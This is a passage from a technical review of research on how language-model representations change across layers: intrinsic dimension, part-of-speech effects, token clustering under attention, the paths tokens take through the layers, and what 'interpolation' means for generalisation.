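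The proof also applies to a layer's whole input, meaning the representations at every position, and not to the last token's representation alone. If 1,000 prompts of the same length all end in "is", their last tokens start as the same vector. Attention then spreads them out by adding information from the rest of each prompt. The true dimension of the set of last-token representations can therefore rise, even though the dimension of all the positions together can't. This may explain part of the rise that Doimo and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. They used the last tokens of exam questions in a standard format, and the estimated dimension rose from 2.5 after the first attention block to 14 around layer 16.

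The choice of points can even reverse a result. Viswanathan and colleagues treated each token in a prompt as a point and found that shuffling raised the peak in dimension. Earlier work used one point per prompt and found that shuffling lowered the dimension. The two results are compatible because the first describes how the tokens of a single text differ from each other, while the second describes how whole texts differ.

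### Function words and content words

*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) measured the dimension separately for different parts of speech, comparing the tokens within each of 539 English documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words. Two of the models, ModernBERT and BigBird-RoBERTa, are encoders, in which every position can use the text on both sides of it. The other two, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, are decoders.

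Their estimator counts each token's neighbours within a certain distance and then within a shorter one. If halving the distance leaves one neighbour in eight, the dimension is 3, because (1/2)^3 is 1/8. To estimate the dimension for determiners such as "the", they average the counts around determiners only, but the neighbours can be any kind of word.

They conclude that function words (determiners, pronouns and prepositions) expand and contract earlier than content words such as nouns. In Gemma, the dimension of function words peaks at layer 6 and again at layers 11 to 13, while that of nouns and adjectives peaks later. But Gemma's verbs and adverbs, which are also content words, peak along with the function words. In BigBird-RoBERTa, the dimension of determiners and pronouns falls for the first half of the model, and then all the parts of speech peak together at layer 13.

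The researchers also tracked changes in neighbours with a measure called information imbalance. For each token, they found the nearest neighbour at one layer and then that neighbour's rank at another layer, where the closest token has rank 1. They averaged these ranks and divided by half the number of tokens. In a document of 1,000 tokens, an average rank of 5 gives 0.01, so the neighbours have hardly changed. A value near 1 means the two layers' neighbours are unrelated.

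In the encoders, function words mostly kept their original neighbours. In the decoders, they changed neighbours the most in the middle layers. Vallisa and colleagues suggest that an encoder can link "the" to the noun after it straight away, while a decoder has to process the noun first. This can't be the whole explanation, because in a decoder the representation of "the" never receives information from later words. A more likely reason is that the model is predicting the next word, which could move "the" away from other determiners and towards tokens in contexts where similar words are likely to come next.

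A simple classifier told function words from content words with 88% accuracy, using only each token's dimension and neighbour changes across the layers of all four models. When the researchers shuffled the order of each token's measurements, accuracy fell to 59%. So a token's neighbourhood contains information about its grammatical role, but this doesn't show that the models use the neighbourhood to work out grammar.

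In another experiment, the same researchers trained classifiers to identify the specialty of each of 928 medical abstracts from the average representation of either its function words or its content words. The classifiers using content words did well from the earliest layers of both encoders. Those using function words started far behind but almost caught up after about layer 19. By then, the representation of a word like "of" had gained a good deal of information from its context about the topic of the whole text.

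### Dimension peaks and decisions

The contraction after a peak might also mark the point where a model settles on an answer. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) tested this idea on 28 models with multiple-choice questions. At each layer, they estimated the dimension of the last token's representations and used the logit lens to measure how often the model's current prediction was correct.

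The dimension of the MLP blocks' outputs usually rose, peaked around the middle of the model and then fell. On COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect, accuracy jumped as the dimension fell. On the exam questions in MMLU, the sharpest rise in accuracy always came after the peak. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the models compress information just before committing to an answer, but stress that this is only a correlation.

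The peak was clear in what the MLP blocks added to the residual stream, but the dimension of the stream itself changed more smoothly. A varied set of additions doesn't have to make the stream equally varied, because the stream also contains everything that earlier layers added. So these results are not direct evidence that the representations themselves expand and contract.

The timing also depends on the logit lens, so part of the sudden rise in accuracy may come from a change in how the model represents an answer it has already computed. Repeating the comparison with a learned lens would show whether the peak still comes just before the decision.

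For simple arithmetic, however, accuracy in the larger Pythia models began to rise right after the dimension of the residual stream reached a low, not a peak. A peak in dimension is therefore not a general sign of an upcoming decision.

### Tokens as interacting particles

Some mathematicians have tried to derive the arrangement of the representations from the way attention works. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues treat the tokens in a prompt as particles on a sphere and the depth of the model as time. Token i then moves according to

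dx_i/dt = P_i(w_i1 x_1 + w_i2 x_2 + ... + w_in x_n)

Here x_i is the token's position, a vector of length 1, and t is the depth. As in real attention, the weights w_ij come from a softmax, applied to β times the dot products of x_i with all the tokens. The number β sets how strongly the weights favour similar tokens. P_i removes the part of the sum that points along x_i, which keeps the token on the sphere.

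For example, take two tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with β = 1. The first token's attention weights are 73% on itself and 27% on the second, so its weighted sum is (0.73, 0.27). Removing the part along (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.27), so the first token moves towards the second. The second moves towards the first at the same speed, and they eventually meet halfway.

Geshkovski and colleagues define an interaction energy as the average of e^(β x_i·x_j) over all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself, divided by 2β. They prove that under their equation this energy never falls and is highest when all the tokens are at the same point. In the example, it rises from 0.93 at the start to 1.36 when the tokens meet. In their simulations, the tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge much more slowly into one. A model of ordinary depth might therefore stop while its tokens are still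 in several clusters.

The equation describes a much simplified transformer with one attention head, no MLP block and the same weights in every layer. The query, key and value matrices are all the identity matrix, so each token attracts the tokens that are similar to it. Every token also attends to all the others, including later ones, as in an encoder.

If the value matrix is instead minus the identity, the tokens repel each other and the energy falls. An earlier paper by the same four mathematicians, *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), proves that the shape the tokens approach depends on the value matrix's eigenvalues. Fedorov, Sander and colleagues prove in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) that with random value matrices, as in an untrained model, two tokens can also end up at opposite points on the sphere.

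Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, added an MLP part and studied the effect of training it. In their model, attention pulls the tokens together in the early layers and keeps them clustered through the middle. Near the end, the MLP part can pull them away again in directions that reduce the loss. A penalty on large weights favours this late separation, because keeping the tokens apart through the middle would mean counteracting attention at every layer. The proofs cover a single step of training and the best possible result of training, and the findings for everything in between come from simulations.

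Geshkovski and colleagues compared their predictions with ALBERT XLarge, an encoder that uses the same weights at every layer, as their equation does. For one paragraph from Wikipedia, the number of token pairs pointing in nearly the same direction grew through all 24 layers. Running the same layer up to 48 times strengthened the effect. These results match the predictions well, but they come from a single paragraph and an unusual model.

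Viswanathan and colleagues ran 2,244 prompts through Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, which are ordinary decoders whose layers all have different weights. In Llama, the average cosine similarity between the tokens of a prompt rose towards the last layers, which fits the theory. But the similarity stayed closer to zero for normal text than for shuffled text. The dimension of the tokens also rose before it fell, and attraction alone would not produce that rise.

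In GPT-2 Large, the trained weights limit how tightly tokens cluster. With random weights of about the same size, most pairs of tokens have a cosine similarity above 0.9 by the fifth layer. With the trained weights, the tokens stay much further apart, and the interaction energy falls over part of the model, which can't happen under the idealised equation. Clustering is therefore partly a result of the architecture, so finding clusters in a model isn't enough to show that it has learned to group similar meanings.

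A high cosine similarity doesn't always mean that vectors have clustered. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If a layer adds (3, 3) to both, they become (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the distance between them doesn't change. In the idealised model, the vectors lie on a sphere, so cosine similarity and distance always agree. They may not agree in a real residual stream, so a test of the theory should normalise the vectors first or report both measures.

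### Neighbours at different layers

Doimo and colleagues give the clearest example of how the neighbours of a representation change across a language model's layers. They clustered the last-token representations of 9,181 exam questions from 57 subjects. When each prompt also included five solved questions, the clusters in the early layers of Llama 3 8B closely matched the subjects. In 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4, over 80% of the questions came from one subject. After about layer 16, only 10 to 20 clusters were left. In a version of the model fine-tuned on such questions, the clusters in the late layers tended to match the letter of the answer instead.

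Without the solved questions, the match with subjects fell from 0.82 to below 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The solved questions came from a set with only five for each subject, so prompts on the same subject probably contained the same five. Some of the early clustering may therefore reflect shared text rather than an understanding of the subject.

Even so, two questions can be neighbours at one layer and far apart at another. Suppose a chemistry question has the answer B. Its nearest neighbour might be another chemistry question with the answer D in an early layer, and a history question with the answer B in a late layer. Copying the neighbour's answer would then give the right letter only in the late layer.

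Small changes at each layer can add up to a large change in the arrangement. If a point keeps 90% of its neighbours at each of 20 steps, and the losses are independent and permanent, it ends up with about 12% of its original neighbours. Anyone who claims that a model answers by interpolating between similar examples therefore has to specify the layer and the distance measure used to judge similarity.

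Interpolation may not explain generalisation even at the layer where the neighbours give the best answers. If questions with the answer B are close together only near the end of the model, the earlier layers have already done most of the computation needed to find the answer. Interpolation could then describe the last step correctly without explaining how the model placed a new question among the right neighbours.

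Most of the neighbours in these studies are also not training examples. Valeriani and colleagues' image models are an exception, since the 90,000 images came from the models' training data. But those models had learned to predict pixels, and the researchers looked at whether neighbouring images belonged to the same class. They didn't test whether the neighbours' pixels could predict the model's output, as interpolation between training examples would require.

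## What path does a token follow through the layers?

If two prompts are neighbours at one layer but far apart at another, their representations have moved differently between those layers. Researchers measure the path each representation takes from layer to layer. Some hope that the shape of the path shows how much computation a prompt requires. Others look for attractors, which are places that nearby representations move towards. If new and familiar prompts moved into the same attractor, a model could give them the same answer, which would be close to interpolation.

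### Length, turning and convergence

The length of a path is the sum of the distances between successive representations:

length = |h_1 - h_0| + |h_2 - h_1| + ... + |h_L - h_(L-1)|

Here |x| is the length of the vector x, h_0 is the embedding and L is the number of layers. To measure how sharply the path turns, let v_l be the update at layer l, or h_l - h_(l-1). The turning angle between this update and the next is

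θ_l = arccos(v_l · v_(l+1) / (|v_l| |v_(l+1)|))

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two updates, and arccos converts it to an angle. The angle is 0 if the path continues straight, 90 degrees (1.57 radians) if it makes a right-angle turn, and 180 degrees if it reverses direction. Many researchers call the average turning angle the path's curvature.

For example, suppose a representation moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1) and finally to (2, 1). Each step has length 1, so the path has length 3, with two right-angle turns. The straight-line distance from start to end is 2.24. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) divides the path's length by this distance to get the length-to-chord ratio, which is 1.34 here and would be 1 for a straight path. Doubling every coordinate doubles the length to 6 but leaves the angles and the ratio unchanged,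 so the angles and ratio are safer for comparing models whose vectors differ in size.

None of these measures determines the model's answer. The path (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2) has the same length, turns and ratio as the one above. But with the earlier toy model's unembedding vectors, the original path ends with a 72% probability for token A, and the new one with 71% for token B.

"Curvature" also has more than one meaning. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for the turns between one token and the next at a single layer. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) follows a token across layers but uses the cosine instead of the angle, so its "directional curvature" is highest when the path is straight.

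Another measure, the convergence index, compares the paths of several prompts. At each layer, it is the average distance from the prompts in a category to those outside it, minus the average distance between prompts within the category. Suppose two prompts about animals have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) after scaling to length 1, and one about vehicles has the vector (0, 1). The animal prompts are 0.63 apart and on average 1.15 from the vehicle prompt, so their convergence index is 1.15 − 0.63 = 0.52.

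The index can rise without any convergence, despite its name. If the animals stay 0.63 apart while their average distance from the vehicles grows from 0.70 to 1.15, the index rises from 0.07 to 0.52. Reporting the two distances separately would show whether related prompts move together.

### Curvature and difficult prompts

*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) applied these measures to 150 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens, with 30 in each of five groups: familiar categories (animals, vehicles and emotions), small changes of wording such as "cat" and "a cat", analogies, reasoning in several steps, and ambiguous words. For most prompts, it averaged the representations at all positions, so these paths describe whole prompts rather than single tokens.

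| | GPT-2 Small | TinyLlama-1.1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 22 | 28 |
| Average turn, reasoning (radians) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Average turn, changes of wording (radians) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Highest convergence index | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Highest index with random categories | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The average turn was 41 to 48 degrees for reasoning and 15 to 18 degrees for changes of wording. Analogies fell in between, at about 31 to 35 degrees, according to the paper's detailed results, although its abstract gives them the same range as reasoning. Reasoning prompts also had longer paths than analogies, categories or changes of wording. The sharpest turns came roughly 20% to 45% of the way through each model. Pandey and colleagues suggest that curvature measures the complexity of the computation and might one day help to flag difficult inputs.

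The convergence index was near zero in the early layers and rose from about the middle of each model. In control tests, assigning prompts to random categories brought the index close to zero, so the clusters depend on the real categories. In models with random weights, the differences in curvature between groups of prompts fell below 0.05 radians, so these differences depend on training. Shuffling the order of the layers removed the steady rise in the index, but this is a weak control because shuffling would do the same to any rising series.

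Pandey and colleagues also followed words such as "bank" in two contexts. In GPT-2, the two representations started almost together and ended 5.6 times as far apart. However, the caption to the chart of this result gives a ratio of 6.5 "in mock data", a term that usually means invented numbers used to test a program. Matched words with only one meaning hardly separated, which is surprising because attention brings in different information from different sentences. The caption concerns only this experiment, but it is a good reason to repeat the whole study, and the code is public.

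Even if the numbers are right, they don't show that complexity causes curvature. The groups of prompts differ in their words, punctuation and sentence structure, and probably in length. A fairer test would use problems of the same length and form that need different numbers of steps.

Averaging over positions can also hide turns in the tokens' paths. Suppose one token moves by (1, 1) and then by (1, -1), while another moves by (1, -1) and then by (1, 1). Both paths turn by 90 degrees, but their average moves by (1, 0) twice, so it doesn't turn. The curvature of an average path depends on how well the tokens' movements match, as well as on how much each path turns.

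The first token can also dominate the average. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few tokens in Llama and Qwen models have entries in the middle layers several orders of magnitude larger than normal. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the first token's vector suddenly grows at a certain layer and then points in almost the same direction whatever the input. In a decoder, this vector can't contain information about the rest of the prompt.

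For example, suppose the first token's vector has length 1,000 and the others have length 10. In a five-token prompt, the first token contributes 200 to the average, and the other four together contribute at most 8. With 15 tokens, the first contributes 67 and the others at most about 9. So the average path mostly follows the first token, especially in short prompts, and its curvature may partly reflect the number of tokens. The averages for all prompts would also point in nearly the same direction, keeping the convergence index close to zero at those layers. Pandey and colleagues don't explain how this fits with the rise they found from the middle of Qwen2.5 onwards.

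Path length can depend mostly on the last few layers, because the residual stream vector usually gets longer with depth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that this happens whenever updates point partly along the existing vector. Later layers can then make longer updates to change it by a similar proportion. Suppose a 24-layer model makes 19 updates of length 1 and then five of length 10. The last five account for 72% of the path's length, so a prompt can have a long path just because its final updates are large. Turning angles don't depend on update length, so a turn between two tiny updates counts as much as one between two large ones.

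Damirchi and colleagues tested simple measures of this kind on larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They gave the models questions paired with correct and incorrect answers, and tried to tell the two apart using the lengths of the updates, the changes in these lengths, the curvature or the total path length. Update length worked best, but no measure consistently did as well as picking the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. Averaging over tokens made the results worse. This suggests that the kind of average Pandey and colleagues used discards useful information, though it doesn't directly contradict their findings, because a correct answer isn't the same as an easy question.

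### A shared path with added noise

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to describe thousands of paths with a single equation. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens and ran at least 3,000 of them through GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and representations with 1,024 entries. They followed only the last token of each chunk, because the model uses its representation to predict the next token. The paths clustered tightly around a common route.

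At each layer, the researchers ranked perpendicular directions by how much the representations varied along them. They then kept only the first K directions after every layer and measured how much the model's output changed. With K = 256, about a quarter of the directions, the KL divergence between the new and original outputs was about 10% of that between the outputs for unrelated texts, so most of the prediction was recovered. But the important directions gradually rotate from layer to layer, so the other three-quarters can't simply be deleted from the model.

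This figure of 256 is compatible with other researchers' estimates of around 20 intrinsic dimensions, because a curved surface with few dimensions can extend in many straight directions. A coiled wire, for example, is a one-dimensional curve that extends in three directions.

To predict a representation at a later layer m from its position at layer l, Sarfati and colleagues used this equation:

h_m = R_m S R_l^T h_l + w

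The columns of R_l are the main directions at layer l, ordered by how much the representations vary along them. Multiplying h_l by R_l^T, the transpose of R_l, gives the token's coordinates along these directions. S multiplies each coordinate by the growth in spread between the two layers. R_m then places the new coordinates along the main directions at layer m. The last term, w, is random noise.

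For example, suppose the spread at layer l is 2 along (1, 0) and 1 along (0, 1), and at layer m it is 6 along (0, 1) and 1 along (-1, 0). A token at (2, 1) has coordinates 2 and 1 along the layer l directions. The larger spread triples and the smaller one stays the same, so the coordinates become 6 and 1. Along the layer m directions, these put the token at (-1, 6), before adding any noise.

The researchers drew each coordinate of w from a bell curve with mean zero and variance 0.64e^(0.18m), so the variance grows by about 20% per layer. This equation produced clouds of points that closely resembled the real ones. A linear classifier trained to tell predicted positions from real ones was right 46% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same pattern appeared in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, although the prediction failed at the last layer of Mistral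 and the Llama 3.2 models.

Sarfati and colleagues also ran random sequences of tokens through GPT-2. The paths of these sequences clustered around a route similar to that of real text, although a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. Following the usual route therefore does not show that a model has understood a text or found a good answer.

With random weights, the paths were nearly straight and parallel, tokens kept their neighbours, and the noise no longer fitted the equation. When the researchers randomised only the last 12 layers, the paths stopped at layer 12 and then only spread out a little. The bundle's usual movement therefore results from training. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports a related change in the Jacobians of individual layers. Before training, nearly all layers stretch or shrink small differences along fixed axes. Training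 makes the early and middle layers turn these differences in new directions.

### Information in the noise

The model's weights and the prompt completely determine a token's path through the layers. As Sarfati and colleagues point out, the random term only stands for what their linear map misses. The map uses only the last token's representation at one layer, while the model also uses all the earlier tokens in the prompt.

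An accurate description of the bundle can still be wrong about individual prompts. Suppose four prompts are at (2, 0), (-2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, -1), and a layer makes the first two swap places. The cloud looks the same, so a rule based on its overall shape would predict that nothing moved. But two prompts have each moved 4 units, and the model may now give each one the other's answer. The classifier test wouldn't detect the error, because it compares the two clouds as wholes and doesn't track each prompt's position.

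The fitted noise also hints at this problem, because its variance depends on the layer that the equation predicts but not on the starting layer. So the equation predicts layer 20 about as badly from layer 19 as from layer 12. Since adjacent representations are usually very similar, the equation must be discarding much of layer 19's information about an individual prompt. It treats a representation's departure from the common path as noise, but Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the representation's "meaning" lies in that departure.

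In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) examined this noise in two small Pythia models. For each token in the vocabulary, he averaged the representations at all the positions where that token came next. The path for "dog", for instance, includes the representation of "the" in "he walked the dog". This gave 25,268 average paths from 25,000 Wikipedia articles.

Quemy fitted equations of this general type and used them to simulate complete paths through Pythia-160M, drawing new noise at every layer. The simulated paths stayed too close together. In the middle of the model, their spread was only 53% of the real spread. He then replaced the new noise in each simulated path with the changes in one real token that the equations had left unexplained at each layer. This brought the spread to between 93% and 119% of the real spread at every layer except the last. Part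 of the apparent noise is therefore a difference between tokens that persists from layer to layer.

The average paths were also closer to linear than the individual ones. At full width, a matrix plus a constant explained 57% to 91% of the variation in the average movement, depending on the layer. Allowing for non-linear effects raised this by about 1 to 3 percentage points, and Quemy estimates that about 3% of the average movement was non-linear. For individual representations, the non-linear share was typically 17%. An equation fitted to averages can therefore make the layers look more linear than they are.

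Quemy also compared two ways of predicting a token's next step, testing both on tokens held out of the fitting. One averages the steps of the 64 nearest tokens, and the other applies the same linear map to every token. Yoo's study lacks this comparison, although Yoo fitted a map to the neighbours instead of averaging their steps. When Quemy reduced each representation to 16 coordinates, averaging the neighbours' steps gave the better prediction at 11 of Pythia-160M's 12 layers. With 32 coordinates it was better at only five layers, and with 64 at only one.

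Quemy blames this decline on a lack of data, since the nearest tokens are farther apart when there are more coordinates. That explanation is plausible, but the lack of data is also a practical problem for the interpolation hypothesis, because predicting from neighbours works only if some stored examples are close enough to be useful. The advantage with 16 coordinates may also be partly an artefact of discarding the other coordinates. When Quemy simulated layers that were linear in all 768 coordinates, their effect still looked curved in the 16 that he kept.

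### Returning after a displacement

A common route might exist because the layers pull stray representations back to it. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They found the two directions that accounted for most of the variation in its representations across many texts and layers. They then replaced the model's representation of the sentence "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." with points from a grid in the plane of these two directions, and followed the path from each one.

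After a displacement at layer 7, 15 or 23, the path tended to move back towards its usual course. After a displacement at layer 0, it often ended up far from that course. Recovery was worse still at layer 31, the model's last, where hardly any computation remained to correct the displacement. Recovery was best in the middle of the model, although the abstract places the "attractor-like dynamics" in the lower layers.

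The return may have a simpler explanation than an attractor. Suppose a displacement shifts a representation by 5 units, and the later updates, unchanged, add up to 100 units. The two paths are still 5 units apart, but they would almost seem to meet on a chart 100 units wide. Attention could also bring a representation back, because if the earlier tokens keep their original representations, later layers can copy information from them to the displaced token again.

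The researchers also tested only one sentence, and they measured the return in the same two directions. Each replacement removed everything specific to that sentence from the other 4,094 directions, so a path could return to its usual place in the plane without the model recovering its original prediction.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made much smaller changes to the embedding of a single token in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The resulting displacement grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. Doubling the initial change roughly doubled the displacement in the middle layers. So this model's middle layers preserve small differences, whereas a strong attractor would cancel them. The researchers suggest that the displacement shrinks at the end as the model settles on a prediction.

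The two experiments don't contradict each other, since a model could correct a large, unnatural displacement but preserve a small difference between inputs. But neither shows an attractor in the standard sense. A ball in a bowl settles at the bottom because the same forces act on it the whole time. In a transformer, each layer has different weights and acts only once, so the representation doesn't keep following one rule until it settles.

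Pandey and colleagues call the clusters of related prompts in their study "attractor basins". They didn't displace any representations, so they can't tell whether the layers would have brought them back. Movement towards crowded regions of the space would be another possible sign of attraction. Quemy found that only 48% of tokens moved in a direction of increasing density, compared with 49% when he paired each token's movement with another token's density direction. In simulated data where the points did move towards crowded regions, the share was 100%.

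The result stayed the same when Quemy subtracted the shift shared by all the tokens, which makes up most of their movement and might have hidden a weaker pull towards particular regions. Tokens also tended to stay in the kind of region where they started, whether crowded or sparse. These findings come from two small models and mostly from average paths, but they still make it unlikely that the layers generally work by drawing tokens into dense clusters of similar ones.

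An attractor that produced interpolation would have to bring together inputs with the same answer and keep inputs with different answers apart. Returning to the common route doesn't sort inputs by answer, because texts with different answers all follow that route, and even gibberish follows a similar one.

### Movement and location

Lengths and angles don't capture the direction of movement, so Damirchi and colleagues also trained a detector on the complete update vectors. The detector was an LSTM, a small neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time, and it used the updates for every token and layer to predict whether an answer was correct. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it averaged 79% on eight other benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B. A linear classifier that used the representations at one middle layer averaged 70%, and a network that didn't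 use the order of the updates averaged 73%.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) argues that movement alone "under-determines the computation". In the toy model, what an update does depends on where it starts. Adding (1, 0) to (0, 2) gives (1, 2), where B is the most likely token, but adding it to (2, 0) gives (3, 0), where A is the most likely.

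The paper's detector therefore combines the LSTM with two kinds of information about location, both from six layers between about a quarter and seven-eighths of the way through the model. The first is the direction of each representation, without its length. The second is only a rough region, found by replacing the representation of the answer's last token with the nearest of 128 stored vectors. The researchers trained the detector on one benchmark at a time and tested on the others whether it scored the correct answer above every wrong one.

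| Training benchmark | Linear classifier, one layer | Movement only | Movement and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1% | 63.2% | 75.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.1% | 65.7% | 72.7% |
| HellaSwag | 45.6% | 58.2% | 66.7% |

These are averages over the benchmarks not used to train the detector. Across all six training benchmarks, adding location improved the average by 7 to 12 percentage points over movement alone. The combined detector also had the best average with Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The improvement depended on which layers the location came from. With ARC-Challenge as the training benchmark, location from the first third of Llama's layers hardly helped, while location from the middle third raised the average from 63% to 76%.

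The researchers checked several other explanations for the combined detector's better performance. A movement-only detector with 25.7 million parameters still scored about ten points lower than a combined one with 5.1 million, so parameter count doesn't explain the improvement. Scaling all the updates to the same length didn't produce it either. The location parts contained far less information about an answer's wording than the full representation did, which makes it less likely that the detector was just recognising certain words.

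A representation is the sum of its embedding and all the updates so far, so a complete series of updates leaves out only the embedding, which in Llama depends on the token and not on its context. In principle, a detector could add up the updates and recover nearly all the information about location. In the experiment, a small LSTM didn't learn to do this well enough, even when it was made much wider. Movement alone is certainly insufficient when reduced to lengths and angles, but there is weaker evidence that the full series of vectors is insufficient.

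The scores also depend heavily on how the detectors are trained and scored. Damirchi and colleagues reported 82% for their detector when they trained and tested it on ARC-Challenge with Llama 3.1 8B. In the later paper, the same type of detector scored 62% on the same benchmark and model. The improvement from adding location is more reliable than any single score, because the researchers compared all the detectors on the same questions.

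The part of the detector that uses 128 stored vectors is a simple predictor based on similarity. On Story Cloze, where the task is to choose the right ending for a short story, the nearest stored vector alone classified 88% of the endings correctly, compared with 50% for always giving the more common label. On a set of expert factual statements, the figures were 76% and 75%, so the nearest vector helped very little. The detector learned these vectors to judge answers that the language model had already processed. The results therefore show that correct and incorrect answers sometimes end up in different regions, but not that the model put them there by comparing them with its training examples.

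## What would it mean for a model to generalise by interpolation?

So far, interpolation has meant predicting a new case from the most similar training examples. Researchers also use the word in at least four other ways, which makes some of their disagreements look deeper than they are. In *Fit without fear*, Belkin (2021) described modern deep learning as close to interpolation. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued that interpolation almost never happens. Both can be right, because Belkin used the word to mean fitting the training data exactly, while Balestriero and colleagues used it to mean that a new input lies between old ones.

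### Fitting every training example

In Belkin's sense, a model interpolates if its output matches the label of every training example, even when the label is wrong. Large networks that do this often do well on new data, although statistics textbooks used to warn against it. The classical theory bounds the gap between a model's training error and its expected error by roughly √(c/n), where n is the number of training examples and c measures how wide a range of functions the model can represent. If a model can fit almost anything, c is about as large as n and the bound is useless.

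Fitting the training data exactly can't explain why a model generalises, because many different functions fit the same data. For example, y = x fits the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), but so does y = x + 10x(x - 1)(x - 2). At x = 3, the two functions give 3 and 63. Belkin writes that some exact fits generalise well and others don't, so what matters is which ones training tends to find. An exact fit isn't necessary for generalisation either, since practitioners often stop training before the fit is complete.

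A language model usually can't fit its training text in the strictest sense. If two documents share an opening but continue with different words, no model can give both continuations a probability of 100%. But if each input has only one correct output, a transformer can fit any finite dataset. Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua (2025), in *Exact Sequence Interpolation with Transformers*, prove this by building one in four steps:

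1. **Separate.** Attention and MLP blocks move the tokens until no two sequences share a vector. Suppose the vector (1, 1) appears in two sequences, and attention moves it halfway towards (3, 1) in one and (1, 3) in the other. It ends up at (2, 1) and (1, 2).
2. **Select leaders.** In each sequence, MLP blocks move a few tokens, called leaders, into chosen positions. There is one leader for each token in the required output.
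3. **Collapse.** Attention moves all the other tokens in a sequence onto one of its leaders.
4. **Interpolate.** MLP blocks move the leaders to the required outputs, one at a time.

Despite its name, the last step doesn't blend any answers. Each MLP block uses three ReLU neurons to compute

ReLU(s - γ) - 2 ReLU(s) + ReLU(s + γ)

where s is a token's distance from the chosen leader along one direction. The result is γ at the leader and zero wherever s is more than γ from zero in either direction. The block therefore moves only the tokens in a narrow band, and the band can always be thin enough to contain no other training token.

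The position of this band shows why the theorem doesn't help with new inputs. Suppose a block must move the leader from (0, 0) to (5, 5) and leave a token at (3, 4) where it is. A vertical band reaching 0.1 to either side of x = 0 does this. It also moves a new token at (0, 100) by the full (5, 5), but not one at (0.2, 0), which is 500 times closer to the leader. A horizontal band of the same width around y = 0 fits the training tokens equally well, but moves the new token at (0.2, 0) and not the one at (0, 100).

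The construction is also far larger than any real model. With ordinary softmax attention, it takes 2M + 3N blocks for N sequences with M output tokens in total. Two sentences with three missing words between them take 12 blocks, and a million sentences with one missing word each take five million. Alcalde and colleagues acknowledge that real transformers fit their data approximately with far fewer blocks.

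Marcotte and Bruna (2026), in *Universal interpolation for deep residual self-attention networks*, prove that two attention blocks with random weights, applied repeatedly without any MLP blocks, can turn almost any set of token sequences into almost any other set of the same shape. The weights are fixed before anyone chooses a dataset. Only the order of the blocks and the sign and size of each update depend on the data. There is no limit on the number of layers this might take.

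The result applies to attention without a causal mask, where every token can attend to all the others. In a decoder, the first token attends only to itself, and without MLP blocks its update is linear. If the first token of one sequence starts as the sum of the first tokens of two others, it stays their sum at every layer, even when its target is not the sum of their targets. A decoder without MLP blocks therefore generally can't fit complete sequences exactly once there are more sequences than dimensions. Ordinary decoders also have MLP blocks, which are not linear, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

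A single training error shows that a model does not interpolate in this sense. Even if a model does interpolate, we can't infer anything from that about how it will answer new inputs.

### Lying between the training examples

The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, where the weights are zero or more and add up to one. For three points, it is the triangle between them. Balestriero and colleagues say that a model interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, and extrapolates otherwise. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used this definition.

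In high dimensions, very few points lie inside the hull. Suppose there are 1,000 training samples with 4,096 independent coordinates. On any one coordinate, the new sample is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 values, so the chance that it is neither the lowest nor the highest is 999/1001. The chance that this holds for every coordinate is

(999/1001)^4096 ≈ 0.03%

A point inside the hull must be within the observed range on every coordinate, so the chance of being inside the hull is at most 0.03%. The true chance is much lower, because a point can be within the range on every coordinate and still be outside the hull. For example, the point (0.9, 0.9) is within the range of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) on both coordinates, but outside their triangle.

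With a million samples, the same calculation gives 99%, so it no longer rules anything out. Balestriero and colleagues cite a stronger result for points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions. For large d, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d samples. That threshold is roughly 11 trillion samples for 100 dimensions, and a number with more than 600 digits for 4,096 dimensions.

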